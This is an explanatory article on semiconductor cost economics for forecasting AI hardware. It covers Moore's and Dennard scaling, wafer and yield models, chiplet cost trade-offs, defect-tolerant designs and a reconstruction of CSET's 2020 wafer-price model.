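# Economic models of semiconductor cost and scaling, and their use in forecasting AI hardware

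## Why smaller transistors used to mean cheaper computing

Economic models of semiconductor cost estimate what a computer chip costs to make and how much computing it delivers for the money. They usually start from the price a factory charges to process one disc of silicon and the number of transistors that fit on each square millimetre of it. Chip companies use these models to plan products. People who study AI policy use them because AI depends on huge numbers of expensive chips, so guessing what AI will cost in five years requires guessing what chips will cost. The best-known model in that field, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in 2020, estimates the cost of a fixed number of transistors on each generation of manufacturing technology.

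For about four decades, computing became cheaper as transistors shrank, so predicting the direction of costs took little modeling. Two separate mechanisms caused this, one economic and one physical, and the physical one stopped working in the mid-2000s.

### Wafers, dies and AI chips

A transistor is an electrical switch. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, billions of them today, joined by metal wiring into circuits that store numbers and do arithmetic. Factories make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across for advanced chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the process. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and the factory repeats the cycle with other patterns and materials, over hundreds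 of steps. A second plant then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Contamination or a small error at any step can ruin a die, so manufacturers track their yield, the share of dies that work. Working dies go into packages, which protect them and connect them to the outside.

Processing a wafer costs about the same regardless of the circuit printed on it. A manufacturer who fits twice as many transistors into the same area therefore cuts the cost of each one nearly in half.

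The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name such as 16nm, 7nm or 5nm. These names no longer measure any feature of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer and denser process. Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, Google and AMD, own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. One foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

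AI chips use their transistors differently from the general-purpose processor (CPU) in a laptop. A CPU has to run any program quickly, including programs in which each step depends on the last, so it uses much of its silicon to choose the next instruction and keep data nearby. Neural networks mostly need the same multiplications and additions over large arrays of numbers, so an AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for drawing images, which requires similar arithmetic. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) almost entirely for neural networks.

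### Moore's cost curve

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, the article behind "Moore's law". Its argument is about cost, although people remember it for predicting regular doubling. Moore (1965) asked how many components (transistors, resistors and the like) a manufacturer should put on one circuit to make each component as cheap as possible.

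Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, almost in inverse proportion to their number, because they share the same piece of silicon and the same package. In 1965 the package cost far more than the silicon, so sharing it saved a lot. But a larger circuit also has more places for a defect to land, and past some size the falling yield eats up the saving. If a circuit costs F to make and package, and a share Y(n) of circuits with n components work, then each component in a working circuit costs

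F / (n × Y(n)).

Moore gave no formula for yield, so this example uses an invented one, Y(n) = e^(−n/50), where n is the number of components per circuit and F is the cost of making each circuit, working or not. With 10 components, 82% of circuits work and each component costs 0.12F. With 50, only 37% work, but the cost per component falls to its minimum of 0.054F. With 200, fewer than 2% work and the cost per component rises to 0.27F.

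Moore drew a U-shaped curve of this kind for several dates. The bottom of the U was at about ten components in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 components in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975. Each curve is lower and further to the right than the one before, because cleaner processing lets a manufacturer build larger circuits before yield collapses. The doubling every year, which takes 50 components to roughly 65,000 in a decade, describes the circuit size with the lowest cost per component, not the largest circuit anyone could build. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) added that the curve rises so steeply beyond its minimum that the most complex circuits on sale could not be much more complex than those with the lowest cost per component.

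Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, told Intel's developers that chipmakers sell real estate, and that the price had been about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. That is roughly 25 cents per square millimetre. Each new generation of technology shrank features to about 0.7 of their former length, and so to about half their former area. Because the price of area held steady, the price of a transistor halved. Over thirty years the average price of a transistor had fallen by almost six orders of magnitude. Hutcheson (2006), in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, similarly argued that a chip at the best density costs about the same to make in any year, so the cost per transistor halves each time the number of transistors doubles.

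The price of an acre of silicon stayed roughly level because manufacturers kept finding savings to offset more expensive equipment. No physical law fixes that price, and whether manufacturers still find such savings is discussed later.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Cheap transistors would have been much less useful if packing them together had overheated the chip. Moore remarked in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974).

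Suppose a designer divides every dimension of a transistor and its voltages by κ, and multiplies by κ the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties. The current through the transistor and the capacitance, which is the amount of charge a circuit has to move for each volt, then both fall by a factor of κ. Switching time equals capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it also falls by a factor of κ, making the circuit κ times faster. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of κ². Area falls by the same factor, so power per square millimetre does not change. Dennard and colleagues built transistors at two sizes, with κ = 5, and found that the two sets of electrical measurements nearly matched once they rescaled voltage and current by five.

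The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that κ was about 1.4 per generation in practice. With each generation, a chip of the same size and cost could therefore hold twice as many logic gates, each switching 1.4 times as fast, on the same total power. The same money bought up to 2.8 times as much switching. A model that counts only transistors includes the doubling, which came from Moore's economics, but omits the speed gain from Dennard scaling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) goes further, arguing that chipmakers could not have kept adding transistors for decades without constant heat per unit of area.

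The 1974 paper also identified leakage as the weak spot in scaling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. How sharply the current cuts off below that threshold depends on temperature and does not improve as the transistor shrinks. Leakage was too small to matter for a long time, but by 2005 it mattered a great deal. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, reported that from the 130nm generation onward supply voltages had been falling slowly, if at all, because a lower threshold would have let too much current leak. Designers had added to the problem by doubling clock frequency every generation, where Dennard's rules allowed a factor of 1.4, and power density had already risen thirtyfold.

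In a 1997 talk, Moore calculated that a 10-watt processor taken forward two generations, with five times the frequency and twice the area, would draw 400 watts if its voltage stayed the same. Keeping it at 10 watts would mean cutting the supply from 3.3 volts to about half a volt. The National Research Council put the practical limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts, so clock speeds could not keep rising as they had. Processor performance grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards. Chipmakers kept getting more transistors and used them for several processors working in parallel. This helps only when a program's work can be divided, and AI work is unusually easy to divide.

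### Rock's law

Shrinking transistors also raised capital costs. According to Rock's law, which Moore attributed to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, 2025). *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) applies the same rate to the cost of the tools rather than the factory.

The historical figures roughly fit this pattern. In 1968, Intel spent its first $3 million on its development and manufacturing facilities, all their equipment and its first products. A leading-edge factory in the United States now costs $10–20 billion or more, according to *From Moore’s Law to Market Rivalry*, a 2025 paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. These figures imply that costs doubled every four and a half to five years, though the comparison is rough because factories also grew. Equipment prices rose faster. Moore recalled paying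 about $12,000 for a piece of equipment in 1968 and in 1995 expected to pay $12 million within a couple of years, a doubling about every three years.

Moore's figures roughly show how transistors got cheaper even as the machines that made them became a thousand times more expensive. The newer machines processed no more wafers per hour, but each wafer had sixteen times the area, so equipment cost per unit area of silicon rose about sixtyfold. Meanwhile, line widths shrank from about 10 micrometres to 0.25, which multiplies density by 1,600. Equipment cost per transistor, for one pass through one machine, therefore fell by a factor of about 25. Density had to keep rising much faster than equipment costs because newer processes also needed more passes. Moore was worried by then, and thought "financial realities" would come to set the pace of progress.

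Rock's law also explains why cost models start with the price of a wafer. Few companies had enough orders to keep a factory that cost billions busy, so foundries pooled orders from many designers. As ICLE points out, this turned the fixed cost of owning a factory into a charge per wafer for designers. That charge already includes a share of the cost of the building, tools and research, plus the foundry's profit.

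### Four quantities and one name

The term "Moore's law" has come to cover most of this history. Mollick (2006) traced its meaning from components per chip doubling every year, to components per chip doubling every two years, to chip performance doubling every eighteen months. Moore joked that it now meant almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on semi-log paper. A forecast about AI hardware has to distinguish four quantities.

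The number of transistors per chip can rise because transistors shrink or because the designer uses more silicon, which costs more. Cost per transistor is the cost of making a chip divided by that number. Speed per chip is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, usually floating-point operations (FLOP/s) for AI chips. It depends on the number of transistors, the clock frequency, power and how the designer uses the transistors. Computing per dollar is speed divided by the price the buyer pays, which covers memory, packaging and the seller's profit as well as the die.

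The four can move very differently. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), by Epoch AI's figures. The price rose sixfold while computing per dollar rose seventeenfold, so speed per chip must have gone up about a hundredfold. Nobody could work that out from the cost of a transistor alone. (The pair is also flattering. Epoch AI's long-run trend, a doubling of performance per dollar about every two and a half years, would give only a fivefold gain over the same period.)

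### Why a forecaster wants more than a trend line

The simplest forecast extrapolates from past prices. This works well for long periods but fails when one of the causes of the price trend ends, and past prices alone don't show that this is about to happen.

Moore's revision of his own law shows how explaining a trend can help forecast when it will change. By 1975 the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, in line with his law. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of 20 to larger dies and a factor of 32 to finer lines, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, chiefly in using area that earlier chips had wasted on isolation and wiring. The latest memory chips had almost no wasted area left, so cleverness could contribute perhaps another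 factor of four. Moore therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore correctly predicted that growth would slow, but he expected it to happen later than it did. In 1995 he explained that he had postponed the change by about five years because he knew Intel was preparing denser memory chips. Intel never brought them to market, and growth slowed at once, as his arithmetic had implied. The new pace was close to what changes in die size and line width alone would have given, a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, or a doubling about every 21 months. Moore's breakdown of past growth was therefore a better guide than either the trend line or his inside information.

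Moore's factors covered how many components would fit on a chip, so a forecaster who used them to predict speed would have missed the limits that leakage current imposed thirty years later. A cost model for AI chips likewise splits the price of computing into separate factors: the price of a wafer, the number of dies on it, the share that work, the transistors on each and the arithmetic they perform. If one of these stalls, a forecaster can hold it constant and project the others, but the model can't account for a stall in a factor it omits.

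## From the price of a wafer to the cost of a working die

A company that orders chips from a foundry usually pays for whole wafers, including the dies that turn out not to work. The working dies have to cover the cost of the failures, so

die cost = wafer price / (dies per wafer × yield).

*The role of cost in the integration of security features* (Anagnostopoulos, 2013–14) extends this to a finished chip by adding the costs of testing and packaging, then dividing the sum by the share of packaged chips that pass a final test.

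An example shows how much each term matters. It assumes a 300 mm wafer that costs $17,000, almost exactly the price CSET's 2020 report gives for a 5nm wafer. Each die is square and has an area of 800 mm², close to that of the die in Nvidia's H100, and the process leaves an average of 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

Dies are rectangles and wafers are round, so the pattern at the edge includes partial dies that nobody can use. The usual approximation, which Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, also use, is

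N = π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A),

where N is the number of whole dies, d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of a die. The term before the minus sign is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The term after it estimates the loss at the edge, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

For the 800 mm² die this gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. The edge wastes more than a quarter of the wafer, compared with about 9% for a 100 mm² die, so a large die costs more per square millimetre even on a wafer with no defects.

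Sixty-four is slightly generous. The saw needs a lane between dies, and the outermost few millimetres of a wafer rarely produce good chips. Orenes-Vera, Tureci and colleagues (2023), in *MuchiSim*, a simulator for chips with very many cores, allow 0.2 mm for the lanes and 4 mm for the edge. With those allowances the count falls to 59 and each die costs about 8% more. (They also give a defect density of 0.07 per square millimetre, which is almost certainly a slip for square centimetres. At 0.07 per square millimetre only about 2% of 100 mm² dies would work.)

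### Four models of yield

In these models, a defect is any flaw that makes a circuit fail, such as a particle that bridges two wires, a scratch, or a pinhole in an insulating layer. The 800 mm² die covers 8 cm², so at 0.1 defects per cm² it has 0.8 defects on average. The yield also depends on how the defects are spread across dies. If ten dies have eight defects in total, two dies work when each defect lands on a different die, and nine work when all eight land on the same one. Yield models differ mainly in how much clustering they allow.

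The Poisson model assumes that defects do not tend to cluster. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, it also assumes that defects are points, that every defect causes a fault, and that the defects' positions are independent of one another. The probability that a die has no defects is then e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit area.

B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs relaxed this assumption by letting the defect density vary from place to place and averaging the Poisson yield over the variation. For a given mean density, variation always raises the average yield. Suppose half the dies come from clean regions and half from regions with 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The mean density is still 0.1, but all the dies from the clean regions work and only 20% of the others do, so the yield is 60%, compared with 45% under the plain Poisson model.

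Nobody knows in advance what shape the variation takes, and each choice of shape gives a different formula. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, works through the common ones:

| Model | Yield formula | How defect density varies | Yield of the 800 mm² die | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | e^(−AD) | Not at all | 45% | $591 |
| Murphy | ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)² | Between 0 and 2D, most often near D | 47% | $561 |
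| Negative binomial, α = 3 | (1 + AD/α)^(−α) | Gamma distribution; a lower α means more clustering | 49% | $540 |
| Seeds | 1 / (1 + AD) | Exponential distribution: many clean areas, a few very dirty ones | 56% | $478 |

The negative binomial model is identical to the Seeds model when α = 1, closely matches the Murphy model when α is about 5, and is nearly Poisson when α is above 10. An engineer with defect counts can estimate α as λ² / (σ² − λ), where λ is the mean number of defects per die and σ is the standard deviation. An outsider usually has to guess α, but changing it from 2 to 5 only raises the cost of the example die from $521 to $558.

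The same formula results from multiplying the yields of α especially difficult, or critical, layers, if each has an equal share of the defects and follows the Seeds model. Some authors therefore describe α as the number of critical layers and others as a measure of clustering, which can confuse readers comparing sources.

Real defects do cluster. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* tests a model of clustering against data on 77,000 IBM microprocessors. Among dies that passed their first test, those from regions with many faulty dies failed early more often than those from clean regions. Leachman reports that the Poisson model is accurate for dies up to about 25 mm² and too pessimistic for large ones. According to Semiconductor Digest, the American industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted the negative binomial model. That model is therefore the sensible default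 for a die the size of an H100, and it gives a cost of about $540 per working die.

About $266 of that is the die's own share of the wafer. The other $274 pays for dies that failed.

All four formulas leave out some losses. A faulty machine setting can ruin every die along one side of a wafer, which has little to do with random specks. In one example, Leachman finds an average yield of 43% across 755 wafers. Random defects alone would have given 52%, and systematic problems caused the rest of the loss. A die without defects can still run too slowly to sell, because transistors vary slightly across the wafer. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* treats this separately, as parametric yield.

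### Why designers split large chips

Suppose the designer splits the chip into two halves of 400 mm² each. The wafer now holds 143 dies, 69% of them work, and each working die costs $173. The pair costs $346, which is $194 less than the single large die. About $28 of the saving comes from wasting less silicon at the wafer's edge. The other $166 comes from each defect ruining only 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800 mm².

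This works only if the manufacturer tests the halves before joining them. With independent defects, two untested halves would both work 67% × 67% = 45% of the time, as often as one large die. Testing lets the manufacturer throw away the bad halves and pair the good ones.

Splitting a die saves less when defects cluster, because the defects already fall on fewer dies and so splitting recovers less silicon. It cuts the cost of the silicon by 40% under the Poisson model, 36% under the negative binomial with α = 3, and 30% under Seeds.

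Besides improving yield, splitting a design into several dies, or chiplets, gets around the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose as one die (about 858 mm²). The H100 is already close to this limit. A designer who wants 1,600 mm² of silicon in one package has to use several dies, whether or not this saves money.

### The cost of joining chiplets

The $346 covers two pieces of silicon but not the cost of connecting them. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) presents a cost model that focuses on those connections. The model uses the negative binomial yield formula and takes some of its data from CSET's report, so it isn't an independent check on CSET's prices. It adds three costs that the die formula omits: the area of the links, the loss of good dies during assembly, and the extra design work.

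Each chiplet needs circuits along its edges to send data to its neighbour. Feng and Ma assume, based on AMD's server processors, that these circuits add 10% to a chiplet's area. If each half of the example chip grows from 400 to 440 mm², the pair costs $400. The extra area cancels more than a quarter of the saving from splitting the chip, even before the cost of joining the halves is included.

Assembly can also fail, and it then destroys dies that had passed their tests. In advanced packages the dies sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and the interposer sits on a larger base called the substrate. If each die attaches successfully with probability y₂, and the interposer attaches to the substrate with probability y₃, then for n dies the expected cost of good dies lost is

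cost of the dies × (1 / (y₂ⁿ × y₃) − 1).

If the success rate is 99% for each die and 98% for the interposer, a package with two logic dies worth $400 in total has an expected loss of about $16 per finished package, which is small. But n counts every part attached to the interposer, and AI chips also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the logic dies. With two logic dies and eight stacks, n is ten. The chance that everything succeeds drops to 89%, and the expected loss of logic dies rises to $51 per finished package, with good memory lost as well.

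TSMC evidently does better than that. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported yields above 98% for CoWoS, the foundry's process for mounting dies and memory on an interposer. For a package with ten parts, a 98% overall yield would require each attachment to succeed about 99.8% of the time. At that level, the example loses only $8 worth of logic dies per package, so failed assembly is no longer a strong reason to avoid chiplets.

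The order of assembly also affects cost. If the manufacturer builds the package around the dies, a flaw in the package wastes them. Feng and Ma therefore assume that the manufacturer makes and checks the interposer first and attaches the dies last.

Using these costs, they modelled splitting chips of various sizes into two, three or five pieces. For an 800 mm² chip at 5nm, failed dies accounted for more than half of the manufacturing cost, much as in the example above, and splitting the chip clearly saved money. On the mature 14nm process, better yield saved up to 35%, but links and packaging offset much of that saving, making up more than 25% of the cost on an ordinary substrate and more than 50% with an interposer. Going from three pieces to five saved less than another 10% from failed dies while the overhead kept growing, so two or three pieces are usually enough.

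They also compared the model with AMD's published figures for its own chiplet processors. The die costs were similar, with savings of up to half, but AMD's figures left out the cost of packaging the chiplets together, which came to 30% of the total for the 16-core processor.

Design costs are the larger obstacle for many companies, because each different chiplet needs its own layout and lithography masks. Feng and Ma estimate that an 800 mm² system at 5nm has to sell about two million units before splitting it in two pays for itself. Reusing a chiplet across products spreads its design cost over more units. In their example of three products made from one, two and four copies of the same 200 mm² chiplet, at 500,000 units each, reuse cut the chip design cost charged to the largest product by nearly three quarters. An AI chip made of two identical halves likewise needs only one die design.

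Their comparison probably overstates the cost of splitting an AI chip's logic die in one respect, because it attributes the whole cost of the interposer to the split. An AI chip with HBM needs an interposer anyway, so splitting the die adds only the cost of making the interposer larger or more complicated.

On the other hand, the model ignores speed and power. Orenes-Vera and colleagues assume by default that moving a bit from one die to the next takes 0.55 picojoules, while moving it a millimetre within a die takes 0.15. The $400 pair of half-size dies is therefore not quite equivalent to the single $540 die.

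### Selling dies with faulty parts

A manufacturer can still sell an AI chip that has a defect, because most of the chip's area consists of copies of the same unit, and a broken copy can be switched off. The calculation so far has treated any die with a defect as worthless.

Chipmakers have long sold dies with faulty cores disabled. Willison recalls in *100x Defect Tolerance* that in 2006 Intel sold two-core Core Duo chips with one faulty core disabled under the name Core Solo. Nvidia now plans for faults from the start. The full H100 die has 144 processor cores (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors), and the main version has 132 of them switched on, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. A die with up to twelve faulty cores can therefore still sell at full price.

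This helps more when replaceable cores take up more of the die. Suppose they take up half. The 800 mm² die then averages 0.4 defects in its cores, so it will almost never have more than twelve bad cores, and in practice only a defect in the other 400 mm² ruins it. The yield is therefore that of a 400 mm² die, 69% rather than 49%, and the cost falls from $540 to $387. If cores take up three quarters of the area, the yield is 82% and the cost is $322.

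The buyer gets 8% fewer cores than the silicon could have provided, even on chips that came out perfect. It is still a good trade because the cost per core falls from $3.75 for a flawless die at $540 to $2.93 for a die with 132 usable cores at $387.

Spare cores also weaken the yield argument for chiplets. With no tolerance for faults, two 440 mm² dies save about $140 over a single large one. If half the area of every die can tolerate faults, the saving drops to $58, before packaging costs. I expect this is partly why designers of large AI chips kept to single dies for as long as the reticle limit allowed, though they surely also wanted to avoid slow links between dies.

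Cerebras, which makes a single chip out of nearly a whole wafer, takes the same idea furthest. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) explains that the chip has about fifty times the area of the largest conventional ones. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip fifty times the size of the example die would have about 40 defects, and almost no chips that size would be flawless. But the Cerebras chip has 970,000 tiny cores and ships with 900,000 active, which leaves far more spares than 40 defects would require. Yield depends on how much silicon each defect disables, so a large die with small replaceable parts can have a higher yield than a small die without them.

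### How far defect density moves the result

Defect density is the least certain number in the calculation and one of the most important. These are the costs of the example chip at half and double the original density, using the negative binomial model with α = 3 and no tolerance for faults:

| Design | 0.05 defects per cm² | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.2 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 800 mm² die | $387 | $540 | $958 |
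| Two 400 mm² dies, no links | $289 | $346 | $483 |
| Two 440 mm² dies, with links | $328 | $400 | $575 |

Halving the defect density cuts the cost of the large die by 28%, and doubling it raises the cost by 77%. The choice of yield model also matters more at higher defect densities. The four models give costs within $25 of each other at a density of 0.05, but at 0.2 the costs range from $691 (Seeds) to $1,316 (Poisson).

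The benefit of splitting varies even more. With links included, it is $383 at the highest defect density and $58 at the lowest, so a chip that is worth splitting on a new process may not be once the process matures. Feng and Ma noticed that the advantage of chiplets in AMD's processors likewise shrank as 7nm yields improved.

Defect densities do change this much. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* calculated a density of 1.271 defects per square centimetre from TSMC's 80% yield on a small test chip. At that density, 32% of 100 mm² phone processors would have worked, and about 1% of 800 mm² dies. *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* (Cutress, 2020) reports that the 5nm density had fallen to 0.10–0.11 by August 2020, and gives 0.09 for 7nm three quarters after volume production began. The 0.1 in the example comes from these disclosures.

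Foundries rarely publish defect densities. In April 2025 TSMC showed the defect density of its 2nm process only as a curve beside those of earlier nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Intel said in September 2024, in Sell's *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*, that the defect density of its 18A process was below 0.40. At 0.40, the example die would cost about $2,300. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* gives 0.1 to 0.2 as typical of mature processes and reports an analyst's estimate that 18A has reached the lower end of that range.

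A published yield is useful here only if it comes with the size and type of the die. In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield of nearly 90% for memory test chips on its future A14 process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* cautions that such repetitive test structures don't show how many real processors will work.

An outsider is better off estimating a range than a single figure. Du and colleagues repeatedly draw the defect density and α at random from plausible ranges to estimate how many working chips a given budget is likely to buy. Their ranges cover only older processes. At 28nm, for example, they use 0.03 to 0.05 defects per square centimetre. For a large die on a leading process, even a range of 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre gives costs from $540 to $958.

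## The fixed-transistor model of chip cost by node

The die cost formula covers one process at a time. It isn't enough to compare processes, because a newer process fits more transistors on each die but its wafers cost more. In CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann compared processes by holding the number of transistors fixed. They estimated what a foundry would charge to make the same hypothetical chip on each node from 90nm to 5nm, then added the costs of designing, packaging and running it.

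*Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the foundry part of the model for the four newest nodes:

| Node | Start of mass production | Capital investment per wafer of yearly capacity | Capital consumed per wafer in 2020 | Other costs and markup per wafer | Foundry's price per wafer | Foundry's price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12nm | Q3 2015 | $11,220 | $993 | $2,990 | $3,984 | $331 |
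| 10nm | Q2 2017 | $13,169 | $1,494 | $4,498 | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7nm | Q3 2018 | $14,267 | $2,330 | $7,016 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5nm | 2020 | $16,746 | $4,235 | $12,753 | $16,988 | $238 |

These figures are estimates that TSMC has never confirmed, although TechPowerUp (2020) reported that the blogger who posted them in September 2020 had apparently obtained TSMC's price list. The estimates depend almost entirely on each node's launch date and transistor density.

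### From transistor density to chips per wafer

The hypothetical chip is a 5nm die with an area of 610 mm² and 90.7 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*. That is about 148 million per square millimetre. The die has the same area as Nvidia's P100, a 16nm AI chip from 2016.

Dividing the price of a wafer by the price of a chip gives the model's number of chips per wafer, which is about 12 at 16nm, 22 at 10nm, 40 at 7nm and 71 at 5nm. The wafers are all the same size, so the whole difference comes from transistor density. A 5nm wafer produces 5.9 times as many chips as a 16nm wafer, so the transistors of one 5nm chip would fill 5.9 dies of the same size at 16nm. This matches the real P100, which has 15.3 billion transistors on its 610 mm². The model's chip has 90.7 billion, which is also 5.9 times as many.

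In general,

chips per wafer = usable silicon × transistor density / transistors per chip.

The usable silicon is about 43,500 mm², or 62% of the wafer. At 7nm the implied density is 83 million transistors per square millimetre, so a wafer carries about 3.6 trillion usable transistors, enough for 40 chips. (Tom's Hardware describes the price per chip as including design costs, but the match with the P100 leaves no room for them. CSET adds them later.)

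Seventy-one chips per wafer is optimistic for 5nm. The formula in the previous section gives 88 whole dies of 610 mm². At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 57% of them would work, leaving around 50, and each would cost $336 instead of $238. This matters less for comparing nodes, because the model applies the same allowance to all of them. It would matter if a new process had many more defects than an old one.

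Holding the number of transistors fixed also produces chips too large to make as a single die at older nodes. The hypothetical chip needs about 3,600 mm² of silicon at 16nm, more than four times the reticle limit, and nearly 1,100 mm² at 7nm, which is also over the limit. Only the 5nm version fits on one die. The model in effect treats the older versions as several 610 mm² dies and leaves out the cost of connecting them, so it understates the cost of using older nodes. In practice, designers put fewer transistors on a chip at an older node, as a later section discusses.

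### How the model prices a wafer

TSMC keeps its wafer prices secret, so CSET estimated them from the company's factories and accounts. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, describes and criticizes this method. Scotten Jones had a commercial interest because he ran IC Knowledge, which sells competing cost models, but the arithmetic he describes reproduces the table exactly.

The model starts with the cost of a factory relative to its output. A factory that costs $16.7 billion and can process a million wafers a year, for example, has a capital investment of $16,700 per wafer of yearly capacity. CSET collected such figures for 23 TSMC factory sites, plotted them by date, fitted an exponential curve, and assigned each node the curve's value for its launch year. The four values in the table lie on a curve that rises 8.3% per year, with 16nm at 2015, 10nm at 2017, 7nm at 2018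 and 5nm at 2020.

The model would therefore have given any process launched in 2020 the same capital figure as 5nm. But 5nm made unusually heavy use of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost about $120 million each. Tom's Hardware reports that 5nm uses EUV on up to 14 layers, and that each layer needs one machine for every 45,000 wafers a month. At 14 layers, the machines cost about $3,100 per wafer of yearly capacity, while the model's total rises by only $2,500 between 7nm and 5nm. The two figures don't contradict each other, because EUV also replaces some older equipment, but the trend line can't show whether 5nm cost more than its launch date would suggest.

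CSET then depreciates the equipment, which means spreading its cost over the years in which a company uses it. It writes off 25.29% of the remaining value each year. The 5nm equipment was new at the start of 2020, so depreciation per wafer that year was 25.29% of $16,746, or $4,235. The 7nm equipment was a year and a half old and had kept 64.6% of its value, or $9,213 out of $14,267, so its depreciation per wafer was 25.29% of $9,213, or $2,330.

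The last step turns the capital consumed per wafer into a wafer price. Depreciation averaged 24.93% of TSMC's revenue from 2004 to 2018. If depreciation is the same share of every wafer's price, the price is the capital consumed divided by 0.2493. For 7nm, this gives $2,330 / 0.2493 = $9,346.

"Other costs and markup" sounds like a separate estimate of materials, wages, electricity, research and profit. It is just the remaining 75.07% of the price, and so equals 3.01 times the capital consumed on every node. The price of a wafer is

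wafer price = K × r × 0.2529 / 0.2493,

where K is the capital investment per wafer of yearly capacity and r is the share of its value that remained at the start of 2020. The two constants happen to almost cancel out, so each wafer costs about as much as the remaining value of the capacity that produces it. A 20% error in K or r therefore becomes a 20% error in the price, although depreciation is only a quarter of that price.

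An advantage of the model is that anyone can rebuild it this way from a few published constants. Jones's own models are far more detailed. He draws up a representative sequence of manufacturing steps for every node and estimates the equipment needed by every 300 mm factory in the world. He adds local wages and electricity rates, and the use of hundreds of materials. He reports that the totals closely match TSMC's filings in every quarter from 2000 to mid-2020. But he sells the results, so a policy researcher without a subscription can't check how he arrives at the cost of a wafer.

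### How much of the price is equipment age

The 5nm wafer costs 4.3 times as much as the 16nm wafer. A factor of 1.5 comes from capital intensity, since a factory for the newer process costs more for the same yearly output. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from the age of the equipment. In 2020, a 5nm wafer consumed 25.3% of the original investment and a 16nm wafer only 8.9%, because most of the 16nm equipment's value had already been depreciated.

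Age is a fact about 2020 rather than about 5nm. To remove it, one can price every node as if its equipment were new. The table below does this, and also shows what happens under the accounting rule that TSMC really uses:

| Foundry's price per chip | 16/12nm | 10nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with the equipment ages of 2020 | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| With new equipment on every node | $946 | $611 | $361 | $238 |
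| With TSMC's own depreciation rule, start of 2020 | $673 | $435 | $257 | $169 |

If every node uses new equipment, the 5nm chip is 34% cheaper than the 7nm chip instead of 2% more expensive, because capital per wafer rises by 17% between the two nodes while density rises by 78%. The earlier steps, from 16nm to 10nm and from 10nm to 7nm, save 35% and 41%. These savings are ordinary by the industry's historical standards. An EmbeddedRelated article on foundry economics cites a presentation by Jones that put the average saving at 40% per node between 130nm and 28nm.

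News reports focused on the $233 and $238 figures and concluded that 5nm chips would be no cheaper than 7nm ones. That was a fair reading for a company placing an order in 2020, but it was weak evidence that shrinking transistors had stopped saving money, because the model cannot show 5nm as cheap in its first year.

The model can also be used to forecast prices, though CSET didn't present it that way. Applying the same write-down for another two years cuts the price of a 5nm wafer from $16,988 to about $9,500 at the start of 2022. This is fairly close to EmbeddedRelated's estimate of an average of $8,300 for early 2022. The match is weak evidence for the model, because EmbeddedRelated divided TSMC's 5nm revenue by a wafer count from a trade-press rumour, and the same article notes that TSMC had been raising its prices during the chip shortage. The next section covers better evidence on later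 prices.

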